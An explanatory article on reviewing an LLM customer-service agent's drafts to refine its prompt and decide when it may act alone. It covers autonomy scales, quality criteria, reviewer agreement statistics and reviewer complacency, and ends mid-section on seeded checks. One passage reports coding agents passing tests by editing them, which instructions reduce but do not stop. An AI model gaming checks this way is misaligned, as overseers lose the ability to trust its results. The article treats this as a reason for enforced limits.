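# Using human review to improve an LLM agent's prompt and decide when it may act alone

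## What does it mean to review an agent's drafts before letting it act alone?

Current commercial AI agents are large language models with instructions and tools, which they use to produce messages or actions that affect people or systems. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. An operator who does not yet trust a new agent can have people review every draft, meaning every output or proposed action, before it takes effect. The operator can then use the reviewers' decisions to find where the agent's instructions need work and as evidence for deciding whether the agent may later act without review.

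Suppose an online shop has an agent that drafts 400 replies to customer emails a week and can issue refunds. The shop has written a prompt for the agent, made up of standing instructions, sample replies and reference text such as the returns policy. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, the agent looks up the order, drafts an apology and proposes a refund. A member of staff reads both and records one of three verdicts: accepted as written, accepted after edits, or rejected.

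Suppose she rejects this draft because it tells the customer to post the kettle back, and the shop does not want broken kettles. At the end of the week, someone sorts the faulty drafts by cause. If eleven of them ask for broken goods back, the prompt probably has a gap, and one added sentence may close it. No single sentence will fix unrelated faults, such as a misread date in one draft and a wrong name in another. The shop revises the prompt, and the agent uses the new version to draft the next week's replies for review. Over time, the shop builds a record of how often drafts for each type of case needed no change. It can use this to decide whether the agent may, for example, send replies to delivery questions before anyone has read them. That would save reviewers time, since reading all 400 drafts at two minutes each takes more than thirteen hours a week.

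Using reviewers' verdicts to improve the prompt conflicts with using them to decide when the agent may act alone. Revising the prompt changes the agent somewhat, so verdicts on last month's drafts are weaker evidence about this month's. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes "autonomy certificates" that face the same difficulty. An outside body would certify the highest degree of autonomy for an agent with a particular model, prompt, set of tools and working environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, although the proposal would allow quicker renewal after a minor update.

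### What a new prompt can change

Revising a prompt changes the text that the model reads before each case. Unlike retraining, it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build agents, explain how such text helps using an older idea from cognitive science. A shopping list replaces a hard recall problem with an easy recognition problem, without enlarging anyone's memory. Similarly, the model may never have seen the shop's returns policy in training, but with the text in front of it, it only has to apply the policy. A written procedure also helps because, without one, the model tends to work out a long task afresh each time, and the results vary.

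Improving the prompt has limits. If the model is bad at keeping track of who promised what in a thread of fifteen emails, a better description of the task may not help. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. And an instruction makes a behaviour more or less likely but doesn't guarantee it. Macedo (2026) notes in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* that instructing coding agents not to pass a test by defeating its purpose, for instance by editing the test, reduces this behaviour but doesn't eliminate it. A shop that wants a person to see every refund above €50 before it goes out should therefore put the limit in the payment system as well as in the prompt.

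In practice most teams revise prompts. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the builders of 20 agents in production or pilot use and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models without adjusting the weights. Five used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. The teams said that tuning takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it when the underlying model changes version. Prompts may need rework too, and one team kept an old model running beside its successor because prompts and tests fitted to the old one broke on the new one. Fine-tuning was worth the effort in some settings, such as when business-specific knowledge improved results. Three of the four teams with strict limits on response time also used it, but an email agent doesn't have such limits.

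Writing prompts is still mostly manual work. In the survey that Pan and colleagues ran alongside the interviews, people had written the prompts for 79% of 53 deployed agents by hand, sometimes with a language model's help, while 9% had prompts from automatic optimisers. About half of the surveyed agents used prompts under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A few prompts ran past 10,000 tokens, and the interviews suggest that these were mostly for agents that deal with outside clients and need many guardrails. The shop's prompt would probably also get longer and gain guardrails as reviewers reject drafts.

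### Four places to put the person

The operator can put the human check at different points, and the choice settles both what reaches the customer and what the operator learns.

| Arrangement | What the customer receives | When a person looks at the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | A reply that staff wrote; the agent's draft goes nowhere | Afterwards, if someone compares the two |
| Draft and approve | The agent's reply, after a person has accepted or edited it | Before the reply goes out |
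| Act, then check everything | The agent's reply, at once | Soon afterwards, for every case |
| Act, then check a sample | The agent's reply, at once | Later, for a random share of cases |

Shadow mode is the safest of these for the customer, but collecting evidence from it takes extra work. The agent's reply can differ from the one a colleague sent and still be right, so someone has to judge it, and that is easy to put off because the customer already has an answer. Under draft-and-approve, a person has to judge each draft before the email goes out, so the evidence is collected without extra work. The supervised period is the time during which a person checks every draft this way, and it provides most of the evidence for deciding whether the agent may later act alone.

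The approval process also needs a rule for drafts that no one reviews in time, because a reply that waits unread over a long weekend is a failure of the shop's service even if the reply is correct. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a template in which a request for approval is approved, is rejected or times out, and requests that time out go to a manager.

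Checking an agent's actions afterwards protects customers only to the extent that someone can undo them. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), whether an action is reversible depends on the tool and on how practical it is to roll back, not on who authorised it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) classes a coding agent's change to a repository as reversible and commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how customers use the company's models, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. The shop can send a correction, and it may be able to recover a mistaken refund with some loss of goodwill, but the customer has already read the first message. A check an hour later mostly keeps the agent from repeating the mistake.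 Checking only a sample of replies protects individual customers less, since most faulty replies will fall outside the sample, but it lets the shop estimate how often the agent goes wrong.

Practitioners have shorthand for these differences. In Macedo's definitions, a human "in the loop" approves each consequential action before it runs, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human "out of the loop" lets the agent act alone with occasional guidance. GitLab, a software company, advises practitioners that different steps of one workflow can be at different stages, so one agent can work under several arrangements at once. For example, the shop might check only a sample of the answers about delivery dates while a person still approves every refund.

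### Where the arrangements fall on a scale of autonomy

Researchers were sorting automation into levels long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulation now relies on. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, each named after the role that remains for the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement.

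They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans and drives the work. The agent helps on request, for example by suggesting search terms, and does not carry out an action it has suggested until the user approves it.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** User and agent share the plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
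- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent plans and does the work, and comes back for preferences and expertise. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take over directly.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a credential such as a password, or wants a signature for a consequential action.
- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

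Draft-and-approve fits level 1 better than level 4, even though level 4 calls the user an "approver". The approver at level 4 sees only blockers and consequential actions, while the description of level 1 includes approval of every suggested action. Even level 1 fits loosely, because the operator there also plans the work, whereas the shop's agent writes a whole reply before anyone looks. Shadow mode has no natural place on the scale because the agent changes nothing in the world. Acting with a check afterwards belongs at level 4 if the agent must still ask before, say, a large refund, and comes close to level 5 if it never asks. Whether staff then read every reply or one in twenty hardly affects the level, because the roles describe what a user does while the agent works, not what an auditor does afterwards.

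The placement above also depends on treating the reviewer as the user. But Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and in the shop that is the customer.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, still drew on the scale for its entry requirement of at least level 2. For an operator, the scale's most useful feature is that it separates autonomy from ability. An operator can choose to keep a strong agent at level 1 or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, concludes that capability benchmarks are therefore not enough to measure autonomy, and that an evaluation should also record how much user involvement an agent requests.

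The scale has no rule for moving from one level to the next. Feng and colleagues call their sketches of each level "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They outline a test in which an agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing human help until its success rate reaches a threshold, but they don't specify the threshold. Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at ExxonMobil's technology and engineering company, criticise the scale for offering no explicit decision framework and supply one. A rating of what the agent can do sets the highest level allowed, and reviewers then choose a level at or below it based on whether the risk is acceptable. They judge the risk using the company's existing questionnaires, so an operator without such questionnaires has to create them. GitLab advises operators to write down the success rate they require, and the number of cases behind it, before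 each increase in autonomy, but gives no figure for either. Operators therefore have to base their rules for moving a task between levels on their own records and their own view of how serious an error would be.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

People who write about this process often call it calibration, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues use it to mean fitting the agent's freedom to the task and the risk when they ask how developers can "calibrate" an agent's autonomy. Reviewing drafts in order to revise a prompt and relax supervision is calibration in this sense, because the operator adjusts the agent's instructions and freedom to its demonstrated performance.

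In statistics, calibration is a match between stated confidence and accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain. An agent could be perfectly calibrated and still be unfit to act alone. If the shop's agent gave every draft a confidence of 70%, and 70% of the drafts were acceptable, its confidence would match its accuracy, but 120 drafts a week would be faulty. Conversely, if an agent never states its confidence, an operator can still decide how much freedom to give it by counting the verdicts on its drafts.

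The two meanings overlap when the operator uses confidence to decide which drafts a person sees. Pan and colleagues describe teams that have an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's outputs, score each response. Experts review the low-confidence cases, and people also review a random share of the high-confidence ones. This saves work safely only if the scores separate good drafts from bad ones. There is some evidence that an agent's own hesitation is informative. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company interprets this as a sign that the agent is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but adds that it may still be stopping at the wrong moments.

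### How often a person approves the agent's actions

The lowest figure comes from public templates. Tang and colleagues analysed 6,003 workflows containing a language model that users had shared for n8n, a platform for building automations by connecting apps. For each workflow, they traced the paths from the model's output towards an external action, such as sending an email or a message, and noted any steps in between.

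| What stands between the model and an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A human approval step | 167 | 2.78% |
| Only workflow logic, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable path | 372 | 6.20% |

Leaving out the last two rows raises the share with human approval only to about 4%. But this figure counts designs, many of which are likely tutorials or demonstrations, and a company that adopts a template may add its own approval step. The detection rule was also strict because it required explicit signs of approval. It could easily miss workflows like one of the paper's own examples, which saves each email reply as a draft for a person to send and so includes human review in practice.

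Among coding agents the share is higher. Macedo classified all 50 entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue of loop specifications, which are reusable instructions that let a coding agent work towards a goal, check its own result and decide when to stop. Eighteen of the loops (36%) include human approval, mostly where an action is destructive, financial or external, or touches a live system. Only one loop relies on a human checkpoint as its main check. Seventy percent rely on automatic tests or fixed rules, which can check code but mostly can't check a reply to an annoyed customer. The sample is small and comes from one catalogue, and a single author classified it.

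Studies of agents in use find far more human involvement. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of the 31 deployed agents with a survey answer about evaluation methods relied on people to check outputs, and 68% of 60 agents ran for at most about ten steps before a person stepped in. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering.

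These numbers differ partly because the studies count different things. An n8n template counts only if it has an approval step before the action, while "a human in the loop in some way" covers much looser supervision, and a tool call is a far smaller unit than a workflow. The gap between public designs and working deployments may also be real, if operators add people once the agent is dealing with their own customers. None of the four studies measures how many email agents like the shop's have a person reading every draft.

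Anthropic found that Claude Code users turn off approval more often as they gain experience. The default settings require the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so many of them were evidently still watching. The data don't show why users turned approval off, or whether anyone had first counted how often the agent was right.

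## What counts as a good enough draft?

A record of verdicts is useful only if the reviewers applied the same standard throughout. Most operators start from an aim such as "helpful replies", which two reviewers can interpret differently. Suppose a customer asks "Where is my parcel?" and the agent drafts a friendly explanation of how to use the carrier's tracking page. One reviewer accepts the draft because everything in it is true. Another rejects it because the customer still doesn't know where her parcel is. The quality bar, the written standard that a draft must meet, should settle such cases in advance.

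### Turning an aim into criteria

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a documentation template for people who use LLM judges, splits this work into steps that suit human reviewers equally well. The operator first defines the concept, then turns it into explicit criteria with definitions, and notes what the criteria fail to capture. The shop might decide that a reply is helpful if the customer can act on it without writing again and the shop can stand by everything in it. It could then write criteria like these, with examples close to the line:

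| Criterion | Just passes | Just fails | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund matches what the customer paid | €29 back on a €34 kettle bought with a €5 voucher | €34 back on the same kettle | Serious |
| The reply gives out no one else's personal details | "A neighbour signed for your parcel" | The neighbour's name and phone number | Serious |
| The reply answers the question | "Your parcel should arrive on Friday" | Instructions for using the tracking page | Ordinary |
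| The reply follows the returns policy | Tells the customer to keep the broken kettle | Asks her to post it back | Ordinary |
| The tone suits the occasion | One plain apology | Three apologies and an exclamation mark | Style |

A draft passes if it meets all the serious and ordinary criteria. Reviewers record style faults, but these don't fail a draft. Otherwise, a reviewer who dislikes exclamation marks could make the agent look unfit to act alone.

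It also helps to write down where the reviewer should look. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments for agents, gives each of its 16,125 criteria a single expected outcome and lists the evidence needed to verify it. It has about 27 criteria per assignment, which is far too many for an email about a kettle. But the shop can still note that the refund amount has to match the order record, which a reviewer might otherwise not open.

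Serious errors need their own count because a single pass rate gives the same weight to a wrong refund and an unanswered question. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* separated the type of error from its potential for harm. Across 100 patient encounters, the summaries contained invented facts and omitted relevant ones, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average doesn't rule out a dangerous error, so the shop should count each wrong refund.

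### What to record about each draft

The simplest way to grade a draft is pass or fail. This is quick, and it matches the decision the operator eventually faces, since an agent acting alone either sends a reply or doesn't. But it doesn't record how far a draft is from the passing standard, so a draft that barely fails looks the same as a hopeless one, and the agent can improve a good deal before the pass rate changes.

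A draft marked "accepted after edits" should count as a fail if the edit fixed a serious or ordinary fault, and as a pass if the reviewer only preferred different wording. This is because the customer would have received the unedited draft if no one had reviewed it.

Numerical scores capture degrees of quality, but people find it hard to agree on which score to give. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of whether a language model corrects its own answers, two people applied the same five-level rubric and chose the same level only 68% of the time. They couldn't reliably tell a partial correction from an unchanged or worse answer. The study therefore based its figures on two categories and used the finer labels only for description.

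Scores can also let good parts of a draft make up for bad ones. In OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a guide to improving an agent from feedback, the example agent summarises pharmaceutical documents. One automatic check scores each summary by the share of chemical names it preserves and passes scores of 0.8 or higher, so a summary can omit one name in five and still pass. That may be fine for a summary, but a reply that gets four refunds right and one wrong should fail.

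Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the version the reviewer sent. A computer can calculate it for every email without extra work for the reviewer, and it gives a rough idea of how much rewriting the agent leaves to staff. But it is a poor measure of quality. Correcting "you will now receive a refund" to "you will not receive a refund" changes only one letter, while a reviewer who rewrites a greeting to her own taste may change fifty. Any fault she overlooks adds nothing to the distance, and if she rewrites the draft from scratch, the distance mostly measures how differently she and the agent write.

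The shop would do best to have reviewers mark each criterion pass or fail and give a short reason whenever a draft fails. Without the reason, a rejection shows that something was wrong but not what to change in the prompt. In OpenAI's sample feedback, one reviewer marks an output as bad and writes that the information is good but should appear as bullet points. With only the mark, someone revising the prompt might well have looked for factual errors. Another output is marked good, but the reviewer complains about unwanted headings, so comments on accepted drafts are worth keeping too.

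The evidence of how much reasons help is only indirect. In *Continual Learning Exam*, agents that received feedback based on the criteria after a failed attempt and could then retry once completed a median of 5.3 percentage points more of the assignments. Some of that gain may have come from the retry itself.

### The bar moves while people grade

Even a careful operator won't set the right standard before seeing any drafts. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners who had built products or company systems with language models. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. This tool suggests criteria, writes automatic checks for them and keeps the checks that best match the user's grades. In the task provided, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in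 a sentence. The participants graded outputs as good or bad and thought aloud.

Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. The researchers named this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

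Participants also used the same words to mean different things. All of them had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. A passing example and a failing one would have shown the difference at once.

The study was small and its sessions were short, so participants might have settled on stable criteria with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because the criteria changed in response to particular outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs.

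Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services to write criteria twice, first from the request alone and then after reading three model outputs. Both the experts and the lay users added criteria when they noticed errors or gaps. One dietitian, for example, ruled out two diets after seeing a model recommend them. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether a reply was easy to understand before they saw the outputs, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

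In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores for job applications, essays and similar records. These practitioners also discovered their criteria as they went, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. This study shares several authors with the 2024 one, so the work with dietitians and teachers is the more independent confirmation.

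Some changes to the criteria for a good enough draft don't improve them. Szymanski and colleagues also found that, after reading the outputs, experts, lay users and language models all tended to write criteria around features the outputs already had. Criteria written this way can gradually come to match whatever the agent already does. The shop has learned something about its customers if it adds a criterion because they keep asking when their refund will arrive, but it may only have got used to the agent's failures if it drops a criterion because the agent keeps failing it.

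A sensible routine is to write a first version of the standard before reading any drafts, grade a few dozen drafts, revise the standard, and then give it a version number and date. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought everyone should have to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The first version is still worth writing, because the shop can use it later to check whether its standards have slipped. The shop should also ask some customers what they look for. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, experts focused on what information a reply should contain, while lay users focused on whether they could follow it.

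### Regrading old verdicts

When the standard for a good enough draft changes, earlier verdicts are no longer comparable with later ones. Suppose 320 of the shop's 400 drafts pass in week 2. In week 3, the shop adds a criterion that any reply promising a refund must include the date the money should arrive. In week 6, after a month of work on the prompt, 320 of 400 drafts pass again, so the recorded pass rate is unchanged. A reviewer then rechecks the week 2 drafts and finds that 60 of the 320 accepted ones promised a refund without a date. Only 260 of the 400 would have passed under the new standard, so by that standard the pass rate has risen from 65% to 80%.

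With good records, the shop doesn't have to regrade every draft when a criterion changes. After adding a criterion, it only has to recheck the drafts that passed, and only against that criterion. After relaxing one, it only has to recheck the drafts that failed it. The records must list every criterion a draft failed, because a reviewer who stopped at the first fault may have left others unrecorded.

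Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient while the written bar stays the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences from research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying, and unknowingly saw 80 items twice. One repeated their original label on 61 of them and the other on 67. The share of items from 2026 papers that the second annotator labelled annoying rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. The share was flat within each batch, so the annotator seems to have started the second batch with a different standard.

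Drift in reviewers' ratings can look like progress. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea, then do so again a median of 23 days later. For the second round, a system tuned to the first-round ratings chose the AI ideas, but the human-written idea stayed the same, which participants didn't know in advance. The AI ideas' scores rose by 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44. Relative to each participant's shift on the unchanged idea, the AI ideas' scores changed by −0.16 points (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

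The gain of 0.29 points was too small to distinguish from changes in the reviewers. The results don't prove that the reviewers had become more lenient, since the rise for the unchanged idea was not statistically significant, and they don't rule out a small real improvement. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round.

The shop can do this by keeping a fixed set of old drafts and slipping them unmarked among the new ones every month or so. Since these drafts stay the same, a drop in how many pass means the reviewers have changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a similar set for catching changes in a language model that labels text. It suggests 30 to 50 items for yes-or-no labels and 100 as a general default, deliberately including cases on which people might disagree. Human reviewers may remember a striking email, so the shop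 should choose forgettable ones.

A rule for doubtful cases also helps keep reviewers consistent. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to tell a change in an LLM judge from a change in the system it grades, imitated a change in the judge by giving it deliberately harsher instructions. One was to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure between two. If the shop's standard has no such rule, each reviewer will apply her own, which may change from day to day.

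### Do two reviewers apply the same bar?

The direct way to find out is to have two people grade the same drafts without consulting each other. Suppose two members of staff each read 100 of the shop's drafts:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 92 | 3 |
| **First reviewer rejects** | 3 | 2 |

They agree on 94 drafts, which sounds excellent. But each of them accepts 95% of drafts, so they would agree most of the time even if they gave their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₐ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

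κ = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

By chance, both reviewers would accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of drafts and reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so chance agreement (*p*ₑ) is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. If each reviewer had rejected half the drafts and they had still agreed on 94%, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.88.

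*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed for these values. On their scale, 0.37 is "fair" and 0.88 is "almost perfect", though they acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. The two people with the five-level rubric agreed only 68% of the time, but their kappa was 0.54, higher than that of the shop's reviewers, who agreed 94% of the time.

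Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe high agreement with low kappa as a paradox that biases the statistic, and point to Gwet's AC1 as an alternative. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, as 2*q*(1 − *q*) for two reviewers and two verdicts, where *q* is the average share of drafts they reject. The shop's reviewers would get an AC1 of about 0.93. Kappa and AC1 also differ in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of one personality disorder. The pair with the lowest kappa, 0.565, had an AC1 of 0.757. The paper interprets both numbers using Landis and Koch's scale, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* considers inappropriate for AC1.

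The low kappa is a better guide to whether reviewers can be relied on to reject the same drafts. Suppose the second reviewer had accepted all 100 drafts without reading them. She would agree with her colleague on 95, one more than before. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be about 0.95. An operator who looked only at raw agreement or AC1 would conclude that she was doing well.

But kappa is unstable when rejections are this rare. If the second reviewer had changed two verdicts, joining her colleague in one rejection and withdrawing one of her own, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.58. The shop should therefore look at the table itself. Of the eight drafts that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only two. The shop should record these counts before the reviewers talk, since agreement reached in discussion doesn't show how clear the standard was. The reviewers can then compare their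 reasons for the other six, which will often reveal a missing criterion or example. If they both graded a batch with extra borderline drafts, they would have more disagreements to learn from.

### Perfection, the staff's error rate or a fixed tolerance

The bar applies to a single draft. The operator also has to decide how many drafts must meet it before the agent is good enough. There are three common choices.

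Perfection is the easiest standard to state, and applying it requires measuring only the agent. But no number of good drafts can prove that the next one will be good, so taken literally, this standard means reviewing every draft forever. It may also hold the agent to a standard that the staff have never met.

Using the staff's own error rate avoids this, but the shop has to measure that rate, and few shops will have done so. It would need to mix past staff replies with the agent's drafts on similar cases, remove signs of who wrote them, and have reviewers grade them all by the same standard. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* made a similar comparison, scoring notes by physicians and by a language model from 1 to 5. The average scores for correctness seem close, at 4.90 for the physicians and 4.52 for the model, but 13 of the model's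 150 ratings were only a 3, compared with 2 of the physicians' 150. The shop should therefore compare the number of faulty replies, and count serious errors separately, because an agent that matches the staff overall may still make more serious errors.

Many people want AI to do better than the humans it replaces or assists. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed a Copenhagen radiology department after a new AI tool for knee arthritis misclassified its first patient. Staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* found that 64.1% of respondents thought an AI that screens for disease should outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% thought the same of an AI that supports diagnosis. Both surveys were about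 medical tools, and a shop's customers may be more forgiving.

People may ask more of an agent partly because they distrust machines, but a better reason is that its mistakes can be systematic. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* made this point about AI, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. A member of staff who misremembers the returns policy misleads only her own customers until a colleague notices, but a wrong sentence in the agent's prompt can affect every reply on the subject.

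A fixed tolerance is a maximum error rate that the operator chooses directly, such as 2% of replies with an ordinary fault. Setting one doesn't require a study of the staff, but it does require an estimate of how much harm errors do. At 400 emails a week, 2% means eight faulty replies, and the shop has to judge whether saving thirteen hours of reading justifies eight annoyed customers. Without that estimate, the operator is likely to pick a round number that seems plausible. OpenAI suggests that developers can stop revising a prompt once more than 80% of outputs receive positive feedback. That may be a reasonable rule for ending a round of edits, but as a tolerance for unreviewed email it would allow almost 80 bad replies a week.

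The shop could sensibly use both measurable standards. For ordinary faults, its staff's error rate is a fair upper limit, since customers already live with it. For wrong refunds and leaked personal details, the shop should set a fixed and much lower limit based on the harm they do, even if staff sometimes make the same mistakes. The shop's figures will include only the faults that reviewers notice.

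## How far can the reviewers' verdicts be trusted?

If the shop's reviewers reject 40 of 400 drafts in one week and only 12 in a week two months later, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely. The rejection rate doesn't show which, because a faulty draft counts as accepted when the reviewer misses the fault. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a scheme in which an agent earns autonomy one skill at a time, partly by needing few corrections, and they acknowledge this weakness. They recommend monitoring the reviewers too, by occasionally inserting known errors into the work they review, but their small pilot doesn't test this.

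### Why reviewers may miss more as the agent improves

Automation complacency means checking a machine's work less closely than its reliability justifies. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on it and finds that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people who rely on an imperfect decision aid act on its wrong advice or overlook what it didn't point out. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias. At the shop, a reviewer who answers the phone between drafts is particularly at risk of complacency.

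People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even without a machine to trust. In the experiment in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals show this low-prevalence effect too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which expert readers missed 30% of a set of cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the images.

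In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several possible reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence before calling something a target, or be less drawn to features that targets share. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

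These experiments used images, and the effect may differ in size for emails, where the reviewer may have to look up an order or remember a policy. But if the same thing happens with text, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the faults as the agent gets better. Suppose a new prompt cuts faulty drafts from 60 a week to 30, while the share that reviewers catch falls from 70% to 50%. Rejections fall by almost two-thirds, from 42 to 15, but the number of faulty replies that reach customers falls only from 18 to 15.

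Reviewers could be most likely to miss serious errors, because these are usually rarer than other faults. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who reliably notices a clumsy tone may still miss a wrong refund that happens only once a month.

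### How often people catch errors in AI drafts

The experiment closest to the shop's situation comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-written reply to review and edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. The other two failed to recognise an emergency. One missed a possible blood clot, and the other treated a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child as a stomach bug.

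On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits, so at least a fifth of the doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A verdict of "accepted after edits" is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer checked the facts.

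More than one draft in five was faulty, so the rarity of errors can't fully explain these results. Trust may have contributed, since 90% of the doctors said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance. But the doctors weren't replying to real patients, and the study included only 20 doctors and four errors. The shop's reviewers might do much better at checking a refund against an order, so the shop needs to measure how well they do.

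A wrong suggestion can also mislead people who would have got the answer right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reviewers may similarly become easier to mislead if an agent performs well in its first weeks.

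### Measuring what reviewers miss

A seeded check mixes drafts with known faults into the ordinary ones to estimate reviewer sensitivity, the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer catches. Many countries require a similar check in airport baggage screening. As Becker and colleagues describe, the Threat Image Projection system adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag, and screeners learn immediately when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly performance falls below the standard have to take remedial training.

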